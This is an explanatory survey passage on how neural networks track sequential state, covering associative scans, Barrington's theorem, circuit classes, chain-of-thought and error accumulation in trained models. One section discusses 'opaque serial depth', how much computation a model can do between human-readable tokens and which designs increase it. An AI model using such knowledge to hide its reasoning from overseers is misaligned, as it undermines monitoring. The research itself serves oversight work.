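A solver who needs every line of a list of swaps doesn't have to process the lines from first to last. Composition is *associative*, which means that grouping doesn't change the result. Combining f_1 with f_2 and then adding f_3 gives the same result as combining f_2 with f_3 first and then putting f_1 in front. Several helpers can therefore combine different parts of a list at the same time, as long as they keep the parts in order.

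### Eight swaps in three rounds

Suppose five people, A to E, start in rooms 1 to 5, and each of eight instructions tells the occupants of two numbered rooms to swap. Four helpers each take two consecutive instructions. They don't know who will be in which room when their instructions begin, so they work out what those instructions would do to the row ABCDE.

| Steps | Instructions | Effect on ABCDE |
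|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Swap 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 and 4 | Swap 4 and 5, then 1 and 4 | EBCAD |
| 5 and 6 | Swap 2 and 5, then 3 and 4 | AEDCB |
| 7 and 8 | Swap 1 and 3, then 2 and 4 | CDABE |

In the second round, two helpers combine neighbouring results. EBCAD means taking the fifth, second, third, first and fourth entries of the old row, in that order. Applying it to BCADE gives ECABD, the effect of steps 1 to 4. In the same way, steps 5 to 8 turn ABCDE into DCAEB. In the third round, one helper applies DCAEB to ECABD and gets BAEDC, the same row that results from doing the eight swaps one at a time.

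This method is an *associative scan*. Like combining the eight steps one after another, it takes seven compositions, but it does them in only three rounds. This reduces the *serial depth*, the number of operations that must happen one after another, from seven to three. A list of 1,000 steps takes ten rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. The partial results also give the states in between. For example, combining steps 1 to 4 with steps 5 and 6 gives EDBAC, the arrangement after step 6.

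But each helper has to work out what happens to all five rooms, even if the question is only about A. For automata in general, each helper needs a table with an entry for every possible state.

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out such a scan for every finite automaton. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the width grows at most with the square of the number of states. They limit the width to exclude trivial solutions, such as a network that stores the answer to every possible list. That network would need very few layers, but for lists of fifty swaps it would have to store 10⁵⁰ answers.

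### Counting instead of composing

When order doesn't matter, a solver needs even less depth. Liu and colleagues show that one transformer layer is enough for the light switch, because attention can add up the flips at all positions at once and the rest of the layer can work out whether the total is odd. Addition modulo 60 works in much the same way. For any commutative group, a solver can find the result by counting how often each element occurs in the list.

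Counting also works for S3, although order matters there, because one count can give the parity and a second the rotation. Take a row of three items and two instructions. "Rotate" moves every item one place to the right and the last item to the front, and "swap" exchanges places 1 and 2. Consider this list:

rotate, swap, rotate, rotate, swap, rotate

The first round counts the swaps before each rotation, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2. The second round adds up the rotations, counting each as +1 if it follows an even number of swaps and −1 if it follows an odd number, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The two swaps also cancel, so the row ends as it began. Following the list in order confirms this, as ABC becomes CAB, ACB, BAC, CBA, BCA and then ABC again. A list of a million instructions also takes two rounds, since all the counts in a round can happen at once.

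Four items take three such rounds, one for each of the layers of S4. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of transformer layers is enough for a list of any length if the automaton is *solvable*, meaning it contains only groups that break down into commutative layers. This number can be large because it grows with the number of states, and the width of the network in their construction grows exponentially or faster. Some automata need far less. For a corridor of n rooms, where each instruction is to move left or right if there is no wall in the way, two transformer layers are enough for any n.

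### Barrington's theorem

This kind of counting fails with five items, because A5 doesn't break down into commutative layers. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved the much stronger result that lists of five-item permutations can carry out any calculation that a circuit of logic gates can, provided the gates are not nested too deeply.

The proof uses the *commutator* of two operations P and Q, which means doing P, then Q, then undoing P, then undoing Q. Let P move the person in room 1 to room 2, the one in room 2 to room 3 and the one in room 3 to room 1. Let Q do the same with rooms 3, 4 and 5. The four instructions turn ABCDE into AEBDC, so three people move.

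Now suppose that one bit decides whether P and its undoing appear in the list, and another bit decides the same for Q.

| First bit | Second bit | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | ABCDE |
| 1 | 0 | P, undo P | ABCDE |
| 0 | 1 | Q, undo Q | ABCDE |
| 1 | 1 | P, Q, undo P, undo Q | AEBDC |

People move only if both bits are 1, so the list computes the AND of the two bits. Adding the reverse of that final movement to the end of the list gives NOT, because people then move unless both bits are 1. AND and NOT are enough to build any logical formula.

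To nest one gate inside another, replace P and Q with whole lists that compute simpler formulas. The commutator here is again a rotation of three people, and renumbering the rooms turns it into whichever rotation the next gate needs. Each AND uses both of its inputs twice, the second time to undo the first, so every level of nesting makes the list about four times as long. With log₂ n levels, the length is about 4 to the power log₂ n, or n², which is longer than the formula's input but still manageable.

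In a commutative group, P, Q and their inverses always cancel, so the trick fails at the first level. With three items, a commutator is always a rotation or the identity, and rotations of three items commute, so a second level of nesting always gives the identity. With four items, a third level always gives the identity. The solvable groups are exactly those in which enough levels of nesting always give the identity.

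*NC1* is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n. The scan shows that the word problem of every finite group is in this class. *Groups with ALOGTIME-hard word problems and PSPACE-complete compressed word problems* (Bartholdi, Figelius and colleagues, 2019) states Barrington's theorem that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is also *NC1-complete*. This means that every problem in NC1 can be translated into it by a simple procedure in which each bit of the resulting list depends on only one bit of the original input.

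Merrill and colleagues translate S5 into chess. Each permutation becomes a fixed sequence of moves that rearranges five pieces, provided the notation gives only each move's starting and target squares. Working out the final position from such a list of moves is therefore also NC1-complete.

### What follows for a transformer

*TC0* is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their gates can read any number of inputs and some gates output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may again grow no faster than a power of n. These circuits can add, multiply and sort numbers, and solve the word problem of every solvable group. All problems in TC0 are also in NC1.

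William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a TC0 circuit can compute whatever a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes to produce one token. Merrill and colleagues extended this result to state-space models such as Mamba, which look better suited to tracking because they process text with a running state. Together with Barrington's theorem, the transformer result implies that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no amount of training can make a transformer with a fixed number of layers directly give the right product for every list of S5 elements, whatever its length.

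The result assumes that the network stores each number in a number of bits proportional to log n, which lets it count over the whole text. With a fixed number of bits, it can't. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task*, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that the accuracy of a direct answer about the parity of n random bits then approaches 1/2 as n grows. Whether the light switch counts as an easy task therefore depends on how many bits the model uses for each number.

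The result for S5 depends on a conjecture that was still open in November 2026. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a central one in the study of circuits.

 

Nobody has proved that any explicitly described problem needs more than polynomially many gates at every fixed depth. Even for counting circuits of depth three with moderate weights, the best lower bound is only about n^1.5 gates, according to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026). A proof may still come suddenly. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the 1970s. That conjecture concerns circuits that add and multiply, and its proof doesn't settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

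The consequence for transformers is also *asymptotic*, meaning that it applies as lists grow without limit. It doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail. There are finitely many lists of any given length, so a large enough network could store all the answers. A network with more layers can also scan longer lists.

He and colleagues measured how many steps of an A5 product small transformers could compute without writing out intermediate results. The transformers computed about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Doubling the layers roughly quadrupled the number of steps, whereas the number a scan can compute grows exponentially with depth. The figure of 110 may be too low because the lists had at most 128 steps.

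### From the hardest lists to typical ones

For group products, anyone who can solve random lists can solve every list, so the failures this result implies cannot be limited to a few unusual lists. The method is the same random self-reduction that lets a designer set an answer beforehand. Miles (2013), in *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC1*, credits it to Joe Kilian.

Let g_1 to g_n be any list of group elements. Draw h_1 to h_n uniformly at random from the group, let h_0 be the identity, and replace each g_i with

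h_{i−1}⁻¹ g_i h_i

The random elements between neighboring factors cancel as before, leaving only h_n. The new product is therefore g_1 g_2 … g_n h_n, and multiplying it on the right by the inverse of h_n gives the original answer.

For example, with all arithmetic modulo 10, the list 2, 7, 5 sums to 4. If the random numbers drawn are 1, 5 and 9, the new steps are 2 + 1 = 3, −1 + 7 + 5 = 1 and −5 + 5 + 9 = 9. These add up to 3, and subtracting the last random number, 9, gives 4 again.

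The new list is uniformly random regardless of the old one, because h_1 makes the first step uniform, h_2 makes the second uniform regardless of the first, and so on. A solver that is right on 90% of random lists therefore has a 90% chance of being right on the disguised version of any list, even the hardest. Repeating this with fresh random elements and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The repetitions can all run at the same time, so the depth stays fixed.

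Taking the most common answer doesn't work for a solver that is right 30% of the time and off by the same rotation 40% of the time, because its most common answer is wrong. He and colleagues handle such solvers by making h_0 random too. The solver's errors then follow a pattern that doesn't depend on the list, and for A5 a circuit can store this pattern as a table of 60 probabilities. The circuit runs the solver many times and looks for the answer that makes the guesses fit the table.

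Two answers could fit equally well only if shifting the pattern by some element u left it unchanged. Because h_0 is random, shifting by any conjugate of u would then leave it unchanged too. In a simple group, the conjugates of u generate the whole group, so all 60 outcomes, including no error, would be equally likely. If the solver is right noticeably more than one time in 60, the outcomes aren't equally likely, and the circuit can recover the answer.

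So if constant-depth circuits can't solve every list, they can barely do better than guessing on random ones. For A5, their accuracy is at most 1/60 + n^(−k) for any fixed k, once n is large enough. This bound assumes something slightly stronger than TC0 ≠ NC1, namely that each family of circuits fails on some list at every sufficiently large length. TC0 ≠ NC1 guarantees such failures only at infinitely many lengths, and under that weaker assumption the bound also holds at infinitely many lengths.

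He and colleagues use *ceiling* to mean the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits can reach on a task. The table gives the ceiling for long random lists from four groups. The group A4 × Z5, which combines the even permutations of four items with addition modulo 5, is solvable.

| Group | Guessing | Counting once, then guessing | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
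| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

The ceiling for S5 is twice the guess rate because a circuit can count the odd permutations to find the parity of the answer.

How the lists are generated also matters. If almost every list from A5 contains at most three non-identity steps, a constant-depth circuit can pick out those steps and multiply them. Such circuits can therefore reach an accuracy close to 1, although the hardest lists remain as hard as before.

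The theorem concerns uniformly random permutations, but a short argument extends it to random swaps. An even number of random swaps, proportional to log n, gives an element of A5 that is close enough to uniform. The number of possible swap sequences of that length is only a power of n, so a circuit can take a list of elements of A5 and look up, for each one, a random sequence that produces it. A constant-depth solver that did well on random swaps would therefore also do well on A5.

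### Splitting a list between two people

A related question about communication has an answer that requires no conjecture. Two people share a list of 2t steps. One has a_1 to a_t and the other has b_1 to b_t, and the *interleaved product* is

a_1 b_1 a_2 b_2 … a_t b_t

They know that it equals either the identity or one other given element, and they must find out which while exchanging as few bits as possible.

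In a commutative group, two people who each hold part of the list can multiply their own elements and then compare results. If they share some random bits, they need to exchange only a fixed number of bits to compare, however long the list and however large the group. The same is true in any group if one person has the first half of the list and the other has the second half.

Interleaving changes this when order matters. Gowers and Viola prove that for 2×2 matrices with determinant 1 over a finite field, the two people must exchange a number of bits proportional to t log |G|. Up to a constant factor, that is as many bits as one person would need to send the other their whole share. This bound holds even if they only need to do slightly better than guessing. Gowers and Viola conjecture that for non-commutative simple groups, the problem remains hard when many people take part and each sees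 everything except their own share.

However, a task can require a lot of communication without requiring many sequential steps. Suppose that in the three-item example one person has the rotations and the other has the swaps. The direction of each rotation depends on the other person's swaps, so the answer is a sum of t products modulo 3, with one factor from each person. To compute such a sum, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to t. But a circuit given both lists needs only two rounds of counting.

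### Writing the steps down

A written chain of thought removes the limit. To multiply n permutations, a model can write down the running product after every step. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next permutation in the list, so the model can compute it in a single pass. Writing all n entries takes n passes in sequence. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore simulate any finite automaton for as many steps as it has room to write.

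He and colleagues prove that if filler replaces the content of the chain before the model answers, the model can do no better than the ceiling. The small transformers they trained on A5 always gave the right product with their chain, but were right only 1.5% to 1.9% of the time with filler. Filler tokens let the network do more in parallel, but they don't add depth. A chain with a fixed number of tokens can't raise accuracy above the ceiling either.

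The chain must grow with the list, but it doesn't need an entry for every step. If one pass can multiply ten elements, the model needs to write only every tenth product. The small transformers failed to learn this and solved the task only when they wrote every product. This failure seems to reflect a limit of their training, since a four-layer model could compute about 30 products in a single pass.

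Checking a finished chain is much easier than writing it. Each entry has to follow from the previous entry and the step applied to it, and a shallow circuit can check all the entries at the same time.

### How much can go unwritten

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. They describe the network as a circuit whose gates take at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two levels. The exact opaque serial depth is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding it is generally impractical, so they calculate upper bounds.

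At the maximum text length, the bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 levels for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the text adds only 20 levels to the largest model's bound.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, make the definition more specific. They allow any gate that turns two 32-bit values into one, and at most 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, an internal width of d and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

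L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. They found no openly available model with a chain of thought whose depth was above 17,000.

Other designs can go much deeper. If a model passes its internal activity from one step to the next instead of writing text, the depths of the steps add up. A thousand such steps would increase the depth in the example from 5,160 to about five million. Running the same layers in a loop multiplies the depth by the number of loops. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the computation in its Astra model is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4.

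Sheffield and colleagues count written text as an interpretable point even if training has made it hard to read, so that they can calculate the depth before training starts. Their measure therefore limits how much a model can compute between tokens, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the tokens.

The depth of 5,160 is an upper bound that counts elementary operations, and training may never produce a model that uses them all, so a model can't necessarily follow 5,160 swaps. But the bound doesn't rule out longer lists either. A scan of a million swaps takes 20 rounds, which is a depth of only 1,000 even at 50 operations per round. The bound on depth therefore can't explain why a model fails on such a list without writing anything down.

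### Longer forced sequences

The scan works whenever helpers can describe the effect of a block of steps briefly. A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, but a helper can describe any shuffle by listing where each of the 52 cards goes. To force a longer sequence, a task needs a large state and updates whose combined effect has no short description.

Letting the number of items grow with the list increases the required depth only a little. Miles considers products of t permutations of t items. If, as conjectured, NC1 is smaller than L (the class of problems solvable with very little memory), circuits with depth proportional to log t can barely do better than guessing which of two products a list has. But a scan needs only log t rounds, each with depth proportional to log t, so the total depth grows at most with the square of log t.

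A more promising task uses a program in which each line combines two earlier ones:

```
R1 = rotate the people in rooms 1, 2 and 3
R2 = rotate the people in rooms 3, 4 and 5
R3 = R2, then R1
R4 = R3, then R2
R5 = R4, then R3
```

R5 expands to five instructions, and the expanded length can grow exponentially with the number of lines. Bartholdi and colleagues note that for finite non-solvable groups, this *compressed word problem* is P-complete, meaning every problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it. Unless all such problems have circuits whose depth is only a power of log n, some of these programs require a much longer sequence of steps, even though each line only combines two permutations.

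The designer has to choose carefully which earlier lines each line refers to. In the example, each line uses only the two before it, so the complete state is one of 3,600 pairs of elements of A5, and a parallel scan works. If each line instead refers to two random earlier lines, the longest chain of references typically grows only with log n. Each line should therefore use the previous line and one from much further back. Even then, random programs might be easier, because P-completeness concerns the hardest programs.

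*Repeated squaring* comes from cryptography. The solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed it in 1996 as a puzzle that takes a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers.

If N is small, a solver can skip steps. With N = 77 and a starting value of 2, repeated squaring gives 4, 16, 25, 9 and then 4 again, so a solver who notices the cycle can skip ahead. A solver who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead reduce the exponent modulo 6 × 10 = 60. Squaring 2 a thousand times gives 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60, so the result is the same as for 2¹⁶, which is 9 modulo 77. The puzzle therefore assumes that N is too large for the solver to factor and that no other shortcut exists. Nobody has proved either assumption.

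*Iterated hashing* feeds each output of a hash function back in as the next input. If the function behaved like a random one with 256-bit outputs, a solver would have to obtain the 499th output before it could learn the 500th, or else guess the 500th with about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right. The need to compute in sequence is provable for such an idealised function but is an assumption for a real one such as SHA-256.

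Hashing is many-to-one, so different starting values can merge, but this hardly matters at practical lengths. A random function on 2²⁵⁶ values still has about 2²³⁷ possible outputs after a million rounds. Hashing and squaring both repeat one fixed rule, as a cellular automaton does, so a designer who also wants the result to depend on every step has to mix a new random number into each round, much as MD5 mixes in words of the message.

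The main drawback of both tasks for language models is that a single step is hard. The numbers must be large for the assumptions to be plausible, and one evaluation of SHA-256 takes at least 64 rounds of operations on 32-bit words, so a model that gets the 500th hash wrong may have failed at the arithmetic of the first.

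## How trained models compute permutation products

To find out which methods training produces, researchers have trained transformers on lists of permutations, measured their accuracy and examined their internal activity.

### Accurate up to the training length

In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers to give the state of an automaton after each input in a random list of 100. For every finite automaton they tried, including ones built from A5 and S5, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new lists of the same length. They trained each model on at most about a million lists, a tiny fraction of those possible, so memorisation can't explain the result. Individual runs were much less reliable, and some lost accuracy as training continued.

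Liu and colleagues showed that the same transformers did badly on lists longer than 100 for parity and nested brackets, but they did not show this for S5. For parity, accuracy also fell on lists of the usual length that contained an unusual number of 1s. This suggests that the models counted the 1s and then looked up whether the total was odd, which fails for totals that were rare in training. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors in these tests, and neither did a transformer that wrote down its intermediate states and attended mainly to recent text.

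### Four ways to multiply

To identify the method trained models use, Li and colleagues generated a million lists of 100 permutations from S3 and another million from S5. In most experiments they started with Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to give the arrangement after every permutation. The model doesn't receive its earlier answers as input, so it has to compute each answer in a single pass through its layers.

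They considered four algorithms:

- The *sequential* algorithm adds one permutation per layer, so it has the product of the first two after one layer and of the first three after two.
- The *parallel* algorithm needs a fixed number of layers for a list of any length. For S3 it can work by counting swaps and rotations.
- The *associative* algorithm is the scan, which doubles the length of the blocks it has combined at every layer.
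- The *parity-associative* algorithm works out the parity of the result in a few layers and finds the rest with something like a scan.

Each should produce a different pattern when examined with two methods. The first method uses probes, the small classifiers also used in the work on boxes. At every layer, Li and colleagues trained one probe to identify the arrangement and another to identify only its parity.

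*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, since a probe can also find information the model never uses. The researchers take a list of permutations and make a copy that differs only in the first one. They save the model's internal activity on the original list, then run the model on the altered copy while overwriting its activity at the first few positions in one layer with the saved activity. If the model then gives its original answer, those positions still carried the effect of the first permutation at that layer. Repeating this with more positions and other layers shows how the effect moves towards the end of the list, where the model gives its final answer.

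For a list of eight permutations, the four algorithms predict the following.

| Algorithm | Position of the first permutation's effect after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Arrangements a probe can read | Parities a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2, 3, 4 | One more per layer | No sooner than the arrangements |
| Parallel | 8, after a fixed number of layers | All, after a fixed number of layers | All, after a fixed number of layers |
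| Associative | 2, 4, 8 | Twice as many per layer | No sooner than the arrangements |
| Parity-associative | 2, 4, 8, except that parity reaches 8 early | Twice as many per layer | All, after a few layers |

### What the models learned

On both S3 and S5, some trained models matched the associative pattern and others matched the parity-associative pattern. The two methods always gave the same classification for a model. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel algorithm in any model.

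It is not very surprising that the models didn't learn the sequential algorithm. At one permutation per layer, a 12-layer model would get no further than the 13th of 100, whereas a scan needs only seven layers for the whole list. It is more informative that they didn't learn the parallel algorithm on S3, where a solution by counting exists.

In the parity-associative models, some attention heads attended more to odd permutations than to even ones. On S3, the clearest of these heads did so significantly at 90% of the list lengths tested. In the associative models, no head did so at more than about 3% of the lengths.

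Li and colleagues point out that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm, since a different algorithm could produce the same pattern. They also couldn't determine exactly how the parity-associative models compute the part of the answer that parity doesn't determine, though they suspect that memorisation plays a role.

The two types differ most on longer lists. Both are almost perfect up to some length and then fail abruptly, but the associative models generally stay accurate on longer lists. When a parity-associative model starts giving wrong arrangements, those arrangements still have the right parity for a while. In one experiment, five GPT-2 models learned S3 from lists that grew in stages, and all five were perfect at 25 steps. The two that became associative models kept their accuracy at 50 steps, while the three that became parity-associative did not.

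Training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different algorithms. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models learned the associative and parity-associative algorithms about equally often, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative one if they had been pretrained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they had not.

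Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on another task. Models that first learned to predict only the parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. To steer models toward the associative algorithm, the researchers made documents whose only "words" were the six permutations of S3. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic favoured certain words, but nothing in the text involved multiplying the permutations. New models that first learned to predict the next word in these documents always learned the associative algorithm. Documents of uniformly random words had no such effect.

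The permutation task was the same in all these cases. A model had to use every step to solve it, but the algorithm it used depended on the model's design, its earlier training and chance.

### Models that stop at parity

Many models never learn to compute the full permutation. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on S5, 36 at each of three depths. Parity was learned well before the full permutation in 33 of the 4-layer models, 28 of the 8-layer models and 31 of the 12-layer models, and none showed the associative pattern. In a setup closer to the earlier experiments, with Pythia-160M on S3, three of four runs were associative and one was parity-first.

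After the first few permutations, many of Zhang and Li's transformers tracked only the parity. They trained one on S4 for five million updates, and it still gave reliable arrangements only for the first nine permutations. From the 17th to the 100th, its answers had the right parity 99.7% of the time but were fully correct only 8.3% of the time, as expected from guessing among the 12 arrangements with the right parity.

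Once such models stopped being exact, reordering the permutations hardly changed their predictions. Zhang and Li prove that on long random lists, a solver that ignores order can do no better than guess among the permutations with the right parity. The models that stopped at parity did use every step, but they used only whether each permutation was even or odd. On A5, where counting the permutations without regard to order reveals nothing about the product, the transformers scored one in 60, which is chance.

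Recurrent networks took a different route. All six that Zhang and Li trained successfully on A5 passed through a stage in which they encoded the positions of only two of the five items, then became almost perfectly accurate. Knowing two positions leaves three possible even arrangements, and accuracy at that stage was about one in three. When the researchers copied the relevant part of a network's internal activity from one list to another, its predictions over the next 50 permutations followed the copied positions at least 90% of the time. These networks were therefore carrying a partial state forward and updating it.

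The algebra suggests why transformers might not follow individual items. A network that reads in order can use each permutation to update the places of two items. A network that merges blocks can combine their parities, but it can't combine reports about individual items, just as the two helpers couldn't combine theirs after following different people. In a survey of 41 transformer checkpoints, Zhang and Li found none whose errors showed that it was following individual items. They present this as an observation about their models rather than a limit on all transformers.

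### Permutations as program traces

In most of the experiments so far, training supplied the correct state after every permutation, which ordinary text rarely does. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote S5 as Python sessions in which some lines rearrange five variables and occasional print statements show part of the result. The model learns only by predicting the next token. The print statements never show the whole state at once, because a model could then ignore everything before them.

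Siems and colleagues trained the transformer Qwen3-0.6B on sessions of 64 commands. When each command was a swap, accuracy fell quickly as the print statements became less frequent. The model never learned the task when each command was an arbitrary permutation. The paper is inconsistent about whether transformers can learn swaps when print statements are most frequent. The experiments suggest that they can, but Siems and colleagues write in the conclusion that transformers fail even then.

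Liu and colleagues had found a similar contrast on S5. When they hid more of the states during training, their transformers often failed to learn, but an LSTM learned equally well at every level of hiding they tried.

Siems and colleagues compared transformers with DeltaNet, a *linear* recurrent network. It keeps a memory of numbers and updates it at every token by multiplying it by the matrix

I − β k kᵀ

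and then adding new information. The network computes the number β and the unit vector k from the token. Suppose the memory holds two numbers, x and y, and k is (1/√2, −1/√2). The multiplication then leaves x + y unchanged and multiplies the difference x − y by 1 − β. If β is 0, nothing happens. If β is 1, both numbers become their average, which is a many-to-one update. If β is 2, x and y change places.

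The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can mix two values but can't swap them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites a more general theorem that no linear recurrent network can compute parity if all the multipliers it applies to its state are zero or positive. An extended version of DeltaNet allows β up to 2.

The researchers trained both versions and a transformer, each with 280 million parameters, on sessions of up to 64 commands with a print statement at least every eight. They then tested the models on sessions of 128 commands with a print statement every 16. Only the extended DeltaNet learned the task reliably, succeeding in all five training runs. In one trained network, a single head in layer 12 kept β close to 2. Restricting that head's β to values between 0 and 1 sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting any other head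 made no difference.

A better training signal can help a transformer, but the transformer may still fail on lists longer than those it was trained on. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a two-layer transformer with an added feedback layer learned S5 from the internal states of a teacher network. It did much better than a standard transformer trained eight times as long, but still failed on longer lists.

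Rahmani studied a "code world model", a transformer trained on records that show every variable after every line of a program. To run a program, the model writes out each line followed by the new values. On S5 programs, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, mainly because it wrote lines that differed from the program. When Rahmani inserted the correct line each time, 90% of the model's final states were correct after 128 lines.

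This transformer did work step by step, because its output format required it to. But its input included the previous values and the correct next line, so each prediction involved only one update. The 90% result therefore shows that it could apply permutations accurately, but not that it could remember a state without writing it down.

### From small models to large ones

The experiments on small models don't show which algorithm a large general model uses. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same mechanisms to track a situation described in ordinary language. On the box tasks, general models seemed to collect the relevant facts in parallel once they were given the question.

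Models may work differently when counting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined general models, including gpt-oss-120b. One experiment replaced a model's internal activity for a few items in a list with activity from a list that had reached a different count. In 10 of 13 cases, the final answer continued exactly from the transplanted count, so the model was keeping a running total rather than counting again at the end. When models failed on object swaps, they failed to update the state, even though the individual events remained readable.

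Larger size also does little to make up for a lack of training on the task. He and colleagues described A5 problems in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt gave the effect of each rotation on all 60 orientations of an object. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, even on lists of four rotations, whereas the researchers' own four-layer transformers had tracked about 30 steps after training on A5. The Qwen3 models did equally badly on addition modulo 60 in the same format, which a shallow network can solve for lists of any length, so the depth that A5 requires can't explain their failure on four rotations. When the largest model could write out its reasoning, it solved 62% of the four-step problems.

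## How errors accumulate and what current models score

A model that follows a list step by step will sometimes get a step wrong. The effect of that error on the final answer depends on the updates that follow, so a model with the same error rate per step on two tasks can score very differently on them.

### One mistake among invertible updates

Suppose a solver works through a permutation task line by line and applies the wrong permutation on each line with probability e. Because the updates are invertible, a correct step always leaves a wrong state wrong, and only another mistake can restore the correct state. In a group with |G| elements, there are |G| − 1 ways to get a line wrong, and exactly one of them leads from the wrong state back to the correct one.

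Let c_t be the probability that the state is right after t lines, and assume that all wrong permutations are equally likely. Then

c_{t+1} = (1 − e) c_t + (e / (|G| − 1)) (1 − c_t)

The first term covers a right state that stays right, and the second a wrong state that a lucky mistake corrects. The difference between c_t and 1/|G| shrinks by the same factor on every line. Since the solver starts with the right state, its accuracy after n lines is

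c_n = 1/|G| + (1 − 1/|G|) (1 − e|G|/(|G| − 1))^n

For S5, with an error rate of one in 1,000 and a list of 1,000 lines, the chance of a correct final answer is 37.0%. The chance of making no mistakes at all is 36.8%, so mistakes that happen to cancel out add almost nothing. They matter more for the light switch, where any two mistakes cancel, and the same error rate and list length give a 57% chance of a correct answer.

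Real mistakes are less random than the formula assumes. A solver that reads "Alice and Bob" as "Alice and Carl" still applies a swap, so the parity of the permutation stays correct, and three of the five people end up in the wrong rooms.

### One mistake among resets

Now suppose that each line is a reset with probability p. A solver that reads a reset correctly has the right state again, whatever went wrong before. To find out whether its current state is right, look back from the end for the latest line that was either a mistake or a correctly read reset. Any given line is a mistake with probability e and a correctly read reset with probability p(1 − e). Leaving lucky corrections aside, the long-run accuracy is the chance that the search meets the reset first:

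p(1 − e) / (p(1 − e) + e)

With p = 0.2 and e = 0.001 this is 99.5%, and a longer list doesn't lower it.

| Lines | Permutations of five items | Light switch | One line in five is a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 37.0% | 56.8% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 50.0% | 99.5% |

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) produced both kinds of behaviour, errors that persist and errors that are corrected, in one small model, Qwen3-8B. The model processed records one at a time and numbered its answers by adding 1 to its own previous number. At some point after step 100, Serval raised a number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval added a line giving the true number before every later message, the model returned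 to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. Adding 1 is invertible, so it carries an earlier error forward, while the reminder acts as a reset that removes it.

Results from the same model show how much a score can fall when errors persist. Each answer contained a running count, plus a code and a sum that did not depend on earlier answers. In one set of 20 runs, irrelevant text preceded every record. The risk of a first miscount was then about 0.7% per step, close to the 0.6% error rate for the code and sum. But 63% of the 8,000 counts were wrong, because each miscount carried over to later lines. With a constant risk of 0.7% over 400 steps and no recovery, 67% would be expected to be wrong. Relevant text could also cause miscounts. When a list of the codes already seen was placed before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. It never miscounted when nothing was added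 before the records.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Both formulas assume that the error rate stays constant. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with a running sum in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and reported the new total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that previous total was wrong.

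A solver with a constant error rate e per step has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at one error in 100 and 693 at one in 1,000, so small gains in reliability can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. But without written reasoning, models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

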